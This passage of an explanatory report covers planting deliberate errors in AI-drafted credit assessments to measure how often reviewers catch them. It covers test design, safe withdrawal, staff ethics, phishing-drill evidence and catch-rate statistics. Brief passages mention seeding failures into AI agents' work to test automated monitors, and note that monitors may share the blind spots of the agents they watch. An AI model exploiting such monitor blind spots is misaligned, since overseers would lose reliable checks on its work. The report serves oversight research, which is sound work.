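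A weaker model's mistakes also tend to be easier to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to judge solutions written by other models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weak model's solutions often contradicted themselves, while the strong model's tended to make a mistake early and then follow consistently from it. The gap may be smaller for people reading credit assessments, because the judges in this study were AI models and the problems had fixed answers, but there is little reason to expect no gap. The controller also has little influence over which errors a weaker model makes, and its prose may look different from what reviewers usually see. Replacing the whole model with a faulty one is a separate exercise, because it tests for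 a systematic fault.

**Reusing natural errors from past work** is the most realistic method, provided that the errors collected are representative. Specialists can find them by checking a random sample of released assessments against all the source documents. This audit is a better source than the lender's log of corrections, which contains only errors that somebody caught and so leaves out the kinds that reviewers always miss.

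Audits take a lot of time, and the errors they find can be hard to separate. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for finding errors in AI-written optimisation models, uses both natural and planted errors. Experts needed a lot of time to label the natural ones. A single output could contain several errors that affected each other, and some apparent errors were only consequences of an earlier one. The lender also faces the risk that an analyst may remember an old case.

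Natural errors are therefore often more useful as patterns to copy than as finished test items. If the audit finds that the model confuses a parent company's debt with its subsidiary's, the controller can recreate that confusion in a new assessment. The recreated error keeps most of the realism, and the controller can choose where it appears. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for AI hallucinations, distinguishes natural, semi-natural and synthetic hallucinations, and argues that the choice among them determines what a detector is evaluated to recognise.

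### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* consists of a verified output and a copy with one fact changed. The lender might prepare one assessment with a debt of 420 million and another with 42 million, and give them to different analysts. No analyst should see both, because comparing them would reveal the error.

The verified copy shows how often reviewers question the same item when it is correct. Suppose the lender uses 40 pairs, and analysts question the debt in 24 of the altered copies (60%) and 10 of the verified copies. Some of the 24 queries were then probably routine, so 60% probably overstates how often analysts caught the error. If the altered and verified documents were unrelated, the lender couldn't tell whether analysts questioned the debt because of the error or because a company's report was confusing.

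In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026), a chemist, built a protocol around such pairs and tried it on ChatGPT. Her verified case is a student experiment that turns cyclohexene into adipic acid with hydrogen peroxide. The case lists the quantities, the melting point and other measurements, from which anyone who knows the reaction can calculate that the student obtained 55.5% of the maximum possible product. She made five altered versions and ran each of the six cases once, in July 2026, through the free version of ChatGPT, which did not show which model it was using.

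In each conversation, Lavinda asked for a calculation and a brief evaluation, then wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong with the results, and finally asked for a line-by-line audit. The protocol calls for exactly one changed fact, but she acknowledges that three of her versions changed more. The other two are open to a different objection, since their data could be genuine in some circumstances.

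| Intended change | Why it is wrong | Caught in the first reply? | Weakness of the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product weighs 4.80 g instead of 2.20 g | The yield would be 121% | Yes | A wet or contaminated product could weigh that much |
| Melting point falls from 151–152 °C to 133–134 °C | Too low for pure adipic acid | Yes | It also adds a claim that the product is pure |
| Peroxide falls to about one molecule per molecule of cyclohexene | The reaction needs four | No | The stated volume and the stated proportion disagree |
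| 2.75 millilitres of cyclohexene become 2.75 litres | Far too much for a teaching laboratory | No | The amount is possible at a larger scale |
| An infrared signal is assigned to the wrong chemical bond | That bond absorbs at another frequency | Yes | It replaces a description of the data with an interpretation |

These additions matter because they provide other ways to catch the planted error. A model might flag the word "pure" without detecting the wrong melting point, or flag two conflicting statements about the peroxide even if it can't determine how much the reaction needs. Lavinda recommends that future tests compare the two texts automatically, which would reveal any accidental extra change.

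The chatbot caught three of the five errors in its first reply and all five after the message about the teaching assistant. The audit request added none. The second message indicated that somebody suspected a problem, so the lender should not treat errors caught at that point as evidence of what an unprompted reviewer would find. It also led the chatbot to raise speculative doubts about the verified results, although the chatbot kept the correct yield. The pilot shows what a controller needs to record, but with one run per case and a single researcher scoring the replies, it can't establish how often any of this would happen.

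In the case with the wrong unit, the chatbot at first took 2.75 litres literally, concluded that the peroxide would run out first, and calculated a yield of 51.2%. After the second message it recognised the probable unit error, but it claimed that the peroxide would still run out first with 2.75 millilitres and kept the yield of 51.2%. With that amount, the cyclohexene runs out first and the yield is 55.5%. An analyst could likewise detect an error without repairing the result, by correcting the debt to 420 million but leaving the old ratio and the words "low risk" in the draft. The controller should therefore check everything that depends on the changed fact before counting the error as repaired.

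Clean copies can also be hard to score, because a document without planted errors may contain natural ones. Zubeldia and colleagues used panels of AI judges to mark the reviews. Any two judges agreed closely on whether a review had mentioned a planted error, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether a complaint about an unaltered paper was justified, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.58. *To Err Is Human* (2025) examines errors in published AI papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to measure how many their AI checker caught, and had people examine every complaint about 60 published papers to learn how many were right. The lender also needs a person to judge complaints about its clean copies, unless it has verified every statement in them.

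### Difficulty, severity and confirmation by experts

A controller should grade an error's difficulty (how hard it is to find) separately from its severity (how much harm it does if nobody finds it), because a disastrous error can be easy to find, such as one in the headline, while a trivial error can be almost invisible.

Zubeldia and colleagues grade each type of error as subtle, clear or blatant. For figures, a subtle error might change the last decimal place in the summary, a clear one might swap two digits, and a blatant one might make percentages add up to 115. For sources, errors range from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion. Detection generally rose from subtle to blatant, so the grades reflected real differences in how easy the errors were to detect. But the researchers warn that the same grade may mean different things for different types of error. Their subtle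 errors also include "affect" in place of "effect", which would hardly matter if a reader missed it.

The lender could grade difficulty by the work needed to find the error. An easy error contradicts something else in the draft, a medium one requires checking the cited page, and a hard one requires the analyst to combine several documents or notice that something is missing. The lender could grade severity by the credit committee's likely response. A wrong founding date wouldn't affect the committee's decision, while a tenfold error in debt might lead it to approve a loan it would otherwise refuse. If the draft repeats the wrong debt figure consistently, the error is of medium difficulty and high severity. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting mistakes of varying severity when an organisation can't say in advance how serious a mistake must be to matter. Managers can then look at the worst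 mistakes that reviewers missed and decide whether missing them is acceptable.

These grades are predictions, and a trial can check them. Before her pilot, Lavinda rated two of her errors as easy, one as medium and two as hard, and the chatbot's first replies missed exactly the two hard ones. AI models caught Litvak's first set of errors so easily that the test was useless, and he needed several rounds to make the errors harder. That is reasonable for comparing systems, but the resulting catch rates partly depend on when he stopped. If the lender keeps only the errors that its own analysts miss in a trial, it will get a low catch rate however good the analysts are. People outside the test should do the trial, and the controller should keep some errors of every grade.

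Specialists should then confirm that each error is wrong, material and discoverable. Showing them unlabelled versions, as for the reworded judgements about debt, helps to confirm that the error is wrong. This check needs care. For example, Lavinda's product weight of 4.80 grams is impossible for the pure product but quite possible for a wet one. To confirm that an error is material, the specialists can say what decision it would change. To confirm that it is discoverable, one of them should try to find it using only the documents that the analyst will have.

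That last step would probably have removed one of Zubeldia's errors. One table row listed 47,279 galaxies, and the altered copy listed 47,269. The only conflicting figure the researchers mention is a total of about 290,000 in the summary. A difference of ten wouldn't show in a rounded total, so unless the paper gives an exact figure elsewhere, a reviewer can't be faulted for missing this error.

Confirming planted errors takes time, and researchers often limit how much of it they do. Litvak checked only some of his 100 errors by hand and says he is somewhat uneasy about the rest. Yang and colleagues checked their programs in two rounds and report pass rates of 83% and 87%. Lavinda recommends keeping a record for each case with the source, the calculation, the range of acceptable answers, a rating of how ambiguous the case is, and the name of the person who verified it. The controller can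 then settle a dispute without having to work out what the error was meant to be.

### Matching the model's natural errors

Even well-made errors can give a misleading overall catch rate if their proportions are wrong. Litvak drew his errors evenly from 62 categories, and points out that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. The lender can learn how common each category is for its own model from the same audit that supplies natural errors. If most of the natural errors are omissions, most of the planted ones should be too. The controller should also plant some errors that are rare but very harmful, and count them separately.

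Litvak suggests a shortcut for when a full audit is impractical. Reviewers search real documents and sort the errors they find by type. The count for each type is then divided by the fraction of planted errors of that type that they catch. If they catch only 10% of planted omissions, each natural omission they find counts as ten. As he notes, the method fails for types that nobody catches, because a count of zero can't be scaled up. It also assumes that planted and natural errors of each type are equally hard to find, the same doubtful assumption that Mills needed for software.

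The controller should also check that the planted errors include the particular mistakes the model makes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested this by taking 100 pieces of faulty AI reasoning, cutting each one off just before its first mistake, and having an error generator propose 10,000 mistakes for that point. Nearly all the natural mistakes appeared among the proposals. The lender can do a rougher version by checking whether each natural error from its audit has a planted counterpart of the same type, in the same part of the assessment and of similar difficulty. A good match does not guarantee that planted errors will serve their purpose, since training on the ones in this study still failed to teach the models to correct themselves.

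If the planted errors are too easy, the lender will overestimate, sometimes greatly, how many natural ones it catches. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) measures how well AI models locate false statements in long image descriptions, using a score out of 1 that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on natural ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The researchers explain that a planted error is a small change to otherwise correct text, whereas a natural one is linked to how the model produced the whole description. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, so easy errors may still help the lender choose between two review procedures, even though they can't be used to estimate how many natural errors reach the committee.

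*HalluPeer* provides some evidence that planted errors can resemble natural ones closely enough to be useful. A detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 natural errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 conference reviews. However, its false alarm rate was 22.1%, and a detector that raises so many false alarms is more likely to catch all 20. The result also doesn't show that planted and natural errors are equally hard to detect.

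The match between planted and real errors can also worsen. If stronger models make more coherent mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues found, errors copied from last year's model may be too easy a test for people reviewing this year's. The lender should repeat at least a small audit when it changes models, and replace planted errors that no longer resemble the new model's mistakes.

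## How is the test run without alerting reviewers or releasing a planted error?

If neither reader catches the false debt figure, the credit committee may approve a loan because of an error the lender planted. Testing analysts on dummy documents in a classroom would avoid this risk, but analysts who know they are in an exercise won't read the way they do on a busy afternoon. Whoever runs the test has to decide how much realism to give up for safety.

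### The reliance drill

The closest thing to a published procedure for AI-assisted work is the reliance drill, which Hunter and colleagues presented in 2024 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They define over-reliance on AI as trying to follow its advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. A drill tests for this by deliberately making the advice worse.

A missed error suggests over-reliance on the AI draft only if the analyst would probably have avoided it when working alone. An analyst who accepts an incorrect debt figure of 42 million would almost certainly have copied the right one from the company report without the draft, so that miss suggests over-reliance. But if the error is a weak argument about refinancing, the analyst might have made the same argument unaided. To tell over-reliance from an ordinary mistake, the lender would have to have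 some analysts assess the same borrower without a draft. It can skip this if it only wants to know how many errors reach the committee.

Hunter and colleagues set out five steps: choose how to impair the AI, assess the risk, run the drill, check for harm, and correct any over-reliance. The impairment shouldn't be obvious, but it must make the advice worse than what the user would produce alone. If people with enough time normally get a task entirely right, and any slip spoils the result, a small error is enough. If speed matters too, a quick and roughly correct answer may be better than a slow and exact one, so the investigators have to judge how large the error must be to make the advice worse than the user's own work.

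Their main example is an AI tool that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. The model would insert a small but important medical error in perhaps one email in a thousand, and the drill would flag any doctor who tried to send it. The email system would block outgoing messages during the drill, and a doctor could suspend the drill to send an urgent reply. In a poster about the same work, Hunter and colleagues add that managers could choose the timing to avoid critical tasks. At one error per thousand emails, a doctor who answers 20 emails a day would meet a planted error about once every ten weeks. This causes little disruption, but a usable estimate of the catch rate would require many doctors or a long time.

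The organisation first warns users who fail a drill. Those who keep failing might take a course. If failure is widespread, the organisation changes how people work with the AI or, in an extreme case, removes the AI.

Hunter and colleagues propose all this but do not test it. They outline an experiment in which at least 150 medical students would have an hour to answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. One group would work alone and another with AI advice. A third would get the same advice, except that it would be deliberately wrong on one or two unscored questions, followed by feedback. If the third group did worse overall than the second, the drill might have taught the students to reject good advice as well as bad.

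Nobody appears to have published a workplace trial of the drill since. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo Research, their own organisation, has seeded failures into AI agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know of no comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight of AI consists of conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, with little evidence from real workplaces.

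A classroom experiment comes closer to a planted-error test. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built chatbots on a platform that rewrote some replies to make them fluent but wrong. Students couldn't turn this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it. But the platform rewrote replies only when it rated a student's instructions to the chatbot as poor, so weaker designers saw more errors. That makes sense for teaching but would be a bad way to compare reviewers, because those who saw more errors would also differ in skill.

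### Planting an error in a whole workflow

The reliance drill stops as soon as one user fails. In the lender's workflow, an error that gets past the analyst has to continue to the second reader so that the test also covers the later steps. Because the error travels further, the lender needs more precautions.

The person responsible for the released assessments, such as the head of credit risk, should authorise the test in writing. The authorisation should name the workflow, the dates, the largest number of planted errors in circulation at once, and the events that would end the test. Lawyers, privacy staff and employee representatives should see the authorisation before the test starts. Tests that send employees fake scam emails offer a precedent. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses such a programme at UC San Diego Health,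 a large healthcare organisation whose security, legal and research compliance teams approved it.

The lender needs at least two test controllers, so one is always reachable. They shouldn't review assessments or manage the people who do. Someone on the team that runs the AI model also has to know about the test. Otherwise an analyst might report a planted error to that team, and its engineers could spend a week looking for a fault that doesn't exist, or switch the model off. Houston's crime laboratory similarly warned police officers that an analyst might call about a planted case.

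The controllers then write a register of the planted errors. Each entry should give the document and exact place, the original and altered wording, the reference answer, the time of insertion, and the deadline for withdrawal. Reviewers must not be able to open the register, nor must the AI model if it can search the lender's shared folders. Before the test, a controller can compute a *hash* of the register, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and give it to an internal auditor. Nobody can then redefine an error after seeing the results without being noticed. If a planted error has to change during the test, the controller adds a dated entry and leaves the old one in place.

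A planted error tests only the review steps that come after it is inserted. A wrong figure that the controller inserts straight after extraction tests the automated check and both readers, while one inserted after the automated check tests only the readers. Inserting the error earlier provides more information but also gives the error more time to spread into notes, spreadsheets and emails. A cautious lender could start near the end of the workflow and insert errors earlier once its controllers have shown that they can retrieve every copy.

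To follow the error, the controllers need a mark that reviewers can't see. A hidden comment in the document is risky, because an analyst may open the file's properties and an AI reviewer may read the comment as ordinary text. A list of marked record numbers, kept in the release system and outside the documents, is safer. The mark still gets lost when an analyst retypes the figure into a spreadsheet, so the wrong figure should also be easy to search for. A debt of 42.37 million works better than a debt of 42 million if the lender's figures normally have two decimal places.

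The most important precaution is a *hold*, which stops a marked assessment after the last review step and before the committee can see it. The assessment should appear to reviewers to have gone out normally. The hold should last until a controller clears it, so that an error isn't released because a controller is away. A hold can't stop an analyst from telling a loan officer in conversation that the borrower looks safe, so the controllers should avoid borrowers about whom somebody is waiting for an answer.

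Before planting anything false, the controllers should send a harmless marked document through the workflow to check that the hold works. Ho and colleagues had to discard some of their data because faulty settings let a Microsoft filter intercept nearly all the fake emails meant for one group of employees in two of the eight months. Microsoft's software also followed links in some messages, and the researchers had to remove those clicks so they wouldn't count as employees' failures. At the lender, a program that automatically corrects units could correct a planted error before any analyst saw it.

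When an assessment reaches the hold, the controller records what each step caught and replaces the planted error with the verified text. Any useful corrections reviewers made elsewhere in the draft should stay. Someone who hasn't seen the planted version should then read the combined document, because merging can introduce a new mistake.

Withdrawal isn't complete until the controllers have searched for surviving copies in shared folders, email attachments, databases and any spreadsheet that draws figures from the assessment. Backups need a note listing which records to correct if anyone restores them. Copies can also survive in AI systems, including in saved conversations, collections of example assessments, training data, and the search index from which a model retrieves past documents. If the model drafts next quarter's assessment from this quarter's, a forgotten 42.37 million could reappear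 as a natural error, supported by an official document. The controllers should therefore repeat the search after the next quarterly cycle.

### Live work, shadow copies and training rooms

The lender can test reviewers without planting errors in work that it will use. It can give them a *shadow copy*, a duplicate of a current or past case whose result it won't use, or test them in a training room.

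| Setting | What the reviewers experience | Realism | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live work | An ordinary assessment with an ordinary deadline | High | The hold fails, or a stray copy influences a decision |
| Shadow copy | An assessment that looks like ordinary work | High, unless they recognise the case or notice that nobody uses the result | Somebody files the copy as genuine |
| Training room | An exercise that they know about | Low, because they expect errors and have fewer distractions | They draw the wrong lesson from the exercise |

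Shadow copies are probably the best place for a lender to start. They take up reviewers' time without producing a usable assessment, but if a hold fails, the false figure doesn't immediately reach the committee. Live tests become worthwhile when the lender wants to see what happens under real deadlines, or whether an analyst's doubts reach the people who make the decision.

Hunter and colleagues base the decision whether to run a drill live on how confident the investigators are that they can end it before it causes serious harm. They advise less confidence where people work under time pressure, where decisions are open-ended or irreversible, and where few safeguards exist. They rule out live drills in nuclear command and control because misleading an operator there is always too dangerous. For military operators who watch for threats, they suggest long sessions in a training environment,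 which would at least reproduce the strain of staying alert.

The same reasoning rules out live planting in emergency medicine and in any system that acts on an output immediately, such as one that sets drug doses. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recommends training clinicians in simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. The lender should also keep planted errors out of an urgent loan that a company needs to pay its staff, because even a perfect hold would delay the decision.

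### Reviewers who suspect a test

Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded-flaw tests plausibly overstate real-world detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. An analyst who suspects one may open every company report for a week. The catch rate then measures what analysts catch when they try hard, which is useful as an upper limit but isn't the level of review the committee usually gets.

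An analyst who finds a false debt figure may also tell the whole team to look for others. The controllers should allow such warnings, because an analyst who thinks the model is misreading debts ought to tell colleagues. But the controllers should record when the warning was given and separately report any planted errors caught afterwards.

Reviewers can also learn the style of the planted errors. If every planted error is a debt figure with a missing zero, they will soon check every debt figure for missing zeros. The catch rate will rise, while invented sources and omitted warnings get through as before. An audit of released assessments can reveal this, because the number of natural errors in them won't have fallen.

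A phishing experiment described in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) tried to limit both warnings and predictability. Each employee received at most ten fake messages over twelve months in 2024, at random times and never from the same template twice. The lender can likewise choose dates at random, give analysts different errors, and vary the type of error. After the test, the controllers should ask reviewers whether they suspected anything and, if so, when. They can then calculate the catch rate with and without the suspected items, though some reviewers will claim to have known all along.

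The lender must also decide whether to tell its analysts that it runs such tests. Employees at UC San Diego Health knew that phishing tests took place, but not when. Keeping the tests entirely secret shows more accurately how people work when they have no reason to expect one, but only until the first debriefing. After that, everybody knows, and some may wonder what else their employer is testing in secret.

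Announcing the programme without the dates is the better choice for most organisations. The announcement will probably make reviewers somewhat more careful at first, but the lender can let that effect fade by waiting several months before planting the first error. To measure the announcement's effect, specialists can audit random samples of assessments released before and after it. If fewer natural errors get through afterwards, the announcement may have improved the review.

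### The Linux kernel patches

In the best-known case of testing reviewers without permission, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names in August 2020 to send a handful of patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs, but most would have introduced a security weakness. The researchers wanted to know whether the kernel's maintainers, who review proposed changes, would notice. They told nobody in the project. Their safeguard was to write to the maintainer as soon as he or she approved a patch, explain the flaw and offer a correct version before the flawed one entered the kernel.

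In April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned the university from contributing after another member of the research group sent in more poor-quality patches, which maintainers suspected were part of the same kind of experiment. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper within days. Kernel developers then reviewed 435 earlier contributions from the university and found that most were correct but 39 needed fixing. According to the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board, the maintainers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch sent under a false name.

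The experiment caused serious harm even though none of its planted flaws entered the kernel. Maintainers lost time, and honest contributors at the university lost their colleagues' trust. Nobody inside the project could hold a patch back, so keeping the flaws out depended on the researchers sending an email in time.

Ethics review didn't solve the problem either. Wu and Lu didn't seek it at the start because they didn't consider their work research on people, and the university's review board later agreed. But the experiment tested the maintainers' judgement, and only the project could have authorised that. The review board for Ho and colleagues' study also decided that the study wasn't human-subjects research, because the researchers used existing, anonymised data. In that case, though, the healthcare organisation had authorised the tests itself, and its employees knew about them.

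### Deception, blame and distrust

Even an authorised test deceives the lender's analysts, who believe that the model wrote the whole draft when it didn't write the planted passages. Announcing in general terms that some errors may be deliberate reduces the deception, and the lender should tell analysts in a debriefing which ones were. Asking analysts to consent to each planted error would defeat the purpose, but the lender can consult its staff about the rules and let those with strong objections take part only in training-room tests.

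A more realistic test can also require a more serious intrusion on privacy. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that finds its phishing tests too simple. It trains a language model on its staff's emails, has the model write personalised fake messages, and sets up a copy of the university's website to see who logs in. The university records the results anonymously, but that doesn't excuse using private correspondence to create the messages. A lender can make good planted errors from company reports and past drafts, so it doesn't need to read its analysts' email.

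Reviewers may also fear that the lender will use the results against them. The reliance drill encourages this fear to some extent, because it flags individual users and sends repeat offenders on a course. Individual scores can be unfair, since an analyst with a poor score may have received harder errors. In the phishing tests at UC San Diego Health, only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in the least successful fake email, but 30.8% clicked the one in a message about vacation policy. After eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

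UC San Diego Health assured its employees that the results would not affect their employment. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026), the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that companies periodically inject errors into AI outputs and share the results anonymously with the whole team. The lender can support such a promise by recording the review step and replacing names with codes that only the controllers can decipher. In a team of four, people may still guess who missed what. The rules that staff see at the start should state any exception to the promise, such as for an analyst who signs off assessments without opening them.

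Morale could suffer even if nobody gets into trouble. Hunter and colleagues worry that employees will become anxious if they might be tricked at any moment, and they advise investigators to monitor mental health and morale. In phishing research that Ho and colleagues review, employees who volunteered for interviews tended to see the tests as a useful chance to learn, but other studies found extra stress and fatigue from constant warnings. Volunteers may view the tests more favorably than other employees do, so the lender should also survey its staff anonymously.

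A test can also make reviewers distrust good AI output. If the model makes a mistake in 2% of drafts and the controllers plant one in another 2%, the model will seem to the analysts to be wrong twice as often as it is. They may start redoing correct work or, as Hunter and colleagues suggest, switch to AI tools from the internet that the organisation can't monitor. A debriefing should give both error rates and explain the risks of outside tools. The controllers should also compare the false alarm rate before and after the test. If it has risen, they can plant fewer errors or spread them over a longer period.

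### What phishing drills teach

Organisations often hope that a test will also train the people who fail it. In phishing simulations, for example, employees who click the link in a fake email usually see a page of advice. These simulations are a good way to check whether such training works, because they have run for years and produce large amounts of data. Hunter and colleagues regard reliance drills as a broader version of phishing simulations.

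Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees over eight months of simulations in 2023. UC San Diego Health had randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Those who clicked on a simulated message saw a different kind of training in each of four groups, and only an error page in the control group. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, which averaged about 14% across the ten messages, so training prevented roughly one failure in eight.

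More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who completed more of the static pages did worse.

Other field studies are no more encouraging. Rozema and Davis (2025) reached the conclusion in their title, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, after a reproduction study with 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study at another company, found that training helped by reminding people of the threat, while its content contributed little because employees rarely read it. If the same is true of planted errors, a short reminder to check the sources might do as much for the lender's analysts as a detailed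 lesson after each miss.

Failing a test may make the next failure slightly more likely. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 19,341 university employees who received 17 fake phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one message, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. After allowing for these differences, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

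This doesn't contradict the small benefit at UC San Diego Health, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ho and colleagues compared a training page with an error page, whereas Hydari and colleagues compared people who clicked and saw training with people who didn't click. A training page can be better than an error page and still not offset the effect of clicking. Hydari and colleagues suggest that clicking without bad consequences may embolden people. Their estimates rely on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment, so unmeasured differences between employees could account for part of the effect.

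In their data, training pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious message largely eliminated the tendency to click again, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. This is a reason for the lender to tell analysts what to do next time, such as comparing each debt figure with the balance sheet, instead of only showing them the error they missed.

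Feedback might help analysts more than it helped employees in the phishing trials, because an employee can avoid a fake email by ignoring it, while an analyst has to use skill to compare figures with the company report. Still, the lender has little reason to interrupt a test to teach an analyst who has just missed an error. Immediate feedback would reveal the test to the team and spoil the measurements at later steps, and the phishing trials suggest the benefit would be small. The lender can debrief everyone together once the controllers have withdrawn the last error.

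## How is the catch rate calculated, and how many planted errors are enough?

After withdrawing the last planted error, the controllers have a record of where reviewers caught each one. Calculating catch rates from this record takes only division. Deciding how far to trust those rates is harder, because with only a few dozen errors, chance can affect the results a lot.

Suppose the lender runs a new test with 200 outputs. The controllers plant one error in each of 60 and verify that the other 140 are correct. The automated check catches 21 errors, the analysts catch 18 of the remaining 39, and the second readers catch 6 of the remaining 21. The other 15 would have reached the credit committee.

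| Review step | Errors arriving | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 60 | 21 | 35% | 24% to 48% |
| Analyst | 39 | 18 | 46% | 32% to 61% |
| Second reader | 21 | 6 | 29% | 14% to 50% |
| Whole workflow | 60 | 45 | 75% | 63% to 84% |

As before, each step's catch rate counts only the errors that reached it, which makes it a *conditional* rate. Multiplying the share that each step misses gives the end-to-end miss rate:

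(1 − 21/60) × (1 − 18/39) × (1 − 6/21) = 39/60 × 21/39 × 15/21 = 15/60 = 25%

The intermediate numbers cancel out for any number of steps, provided that each rate is calculated from the errors that reached that step.

### Why separately measured rates can't be multiplied

Suppose the lender also tests its second readers on their own, with a fresh set of errors comparable to the original 60, and they catch 50%. If the three steps missed errors independently, the share that escapes would be

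39/60 × 21/39 × 0.5 = 17.5%

That is 10 or 11 errors out of 60, but 15 escaped.

As with Panko's spreadsheet inspectors, some errors are hard for everybody, so those that reach the second readers are mostly hard ones. If 100 errors are half easy and half hard, and two readers each catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, either reader alone would catch 50. Suppose the analyst reads first and misses 10 easy errors and 40 hard ones. The second reader then catches 8 of each, which is only 32% of the 50 that arrive. That leaves 34 errors that get past both readers, compared with the 25 expected if their misses were independent. The whole difference comes from the mix of easy and hard errors, since the readers never influenced each other.

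Review steps can become more dependent when one influences another. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who works with an automated detector. The person does best with two thresholds, requiring more evidence to raise an alarm when the detector hasn't raised one. An analyst who relaxes a little after the automated check passes a draft may therefore be behaving sensibly, but their reading then adds less protection than it would without the check. Steps can also share a weakness. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the AI agents they watch.

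Chance could account for much of the lender's own gap between 29% and 50%, because only 21 errors reached the second readers. The end-to-end miss rate doesn't depend on what caused the gap, because the controllers measured it by sending errors through the whole workflow.

### How uncertain is a miss rate of 25%?

Another 60 errors of the same kind would probably not produce exactly 15 misses. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula for a proportion *p* measured on *n* trials is

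p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 15 misses out of 60, it gives 14% to 36%. The *Wilson interval* is more reliable in small tests. With z = 1.96, its formula is

[np + z²/2 ± z × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For the lender's test, np is 15, z² is 3.84 and np(1 − p) is 11.25:

[15 + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(11.25 + 0.96)] / 63.84 = (16.92 ± 6.85) / 63.84

The interval runs from 16% to 37%. Its centre is 26.5% instead of 25%, because the formula works roughly as if the controllers had planted four more errors and reviewers had caught two of them.

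The choice of formula makes little difference here, but it makes a large difference when reviewers catch nearly every error. If no errors had escaped in the 60 trials, the textbook interval would run from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the workflow was certain to be perfect, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 6%.

In simulations, intervals from the textbook formula can include the true rate much less often than they should. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 items per test, the formula's 95% intervals included the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, found that for high rates and fewer than 50 items, the intervals often included the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. Bowyer and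 colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no results. Anglin considers Wilson sound but prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two catches and two misses to the data and then applies the textbook formula. The lender can use either Wilson or Agresti-Coull.

These intervals cover only chance variation between similar errors, not any difference in difficulty between planted and natural ones.

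### False alarms when errors are rare

Reviewers also flagged 14 of the 140 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of 10% (95% interval 6% to 16%). During the test, 45 of the 59 flags pointed to a planted error.

In ordinary work, far fewer outputs are wrong. Suppose the model makes an error in 2% of 1,000 real outputs, and reviewers catch natural errors as often as planted ones:

- True catches: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.75 = 15
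- Escapes: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 5
- False alarms: 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.10 = 98

Reviewers now raise 113 flags, and only 15 of them (13%) are right. Their skill hasn't changed, but with 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, even a modest false alarm rate produces many more false alarms than catches. An analyst who investigates every flag will spend most of that time on correct figures, and a manager who sees this may start to ignore flags.

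These numbers are rough. The interval for the false alarm rate corresponds to a range of about 59 to 158 false alarms. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are as alert when 2% of outputs are wrong as they were in a test where 30% were wrong, although people tend to be worse at noticing rare errors.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Reviewers can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or by flagging more outputs. Signal detection theory separates *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can detect errors, from *response bias*, which is the person's tendency to report an error given some evidence of one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using the theory to study people who check AI outputs.

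In the usual model, every output gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong. Wrong outputs tend to give a stronger impression than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because some correct figures look strange and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags an output when the impression exceeds a *decision threshold*. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the catch rate *c* and the false alarm rate *f* determine both quantities:

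sensitivity (d′) = z(c) − z(f)

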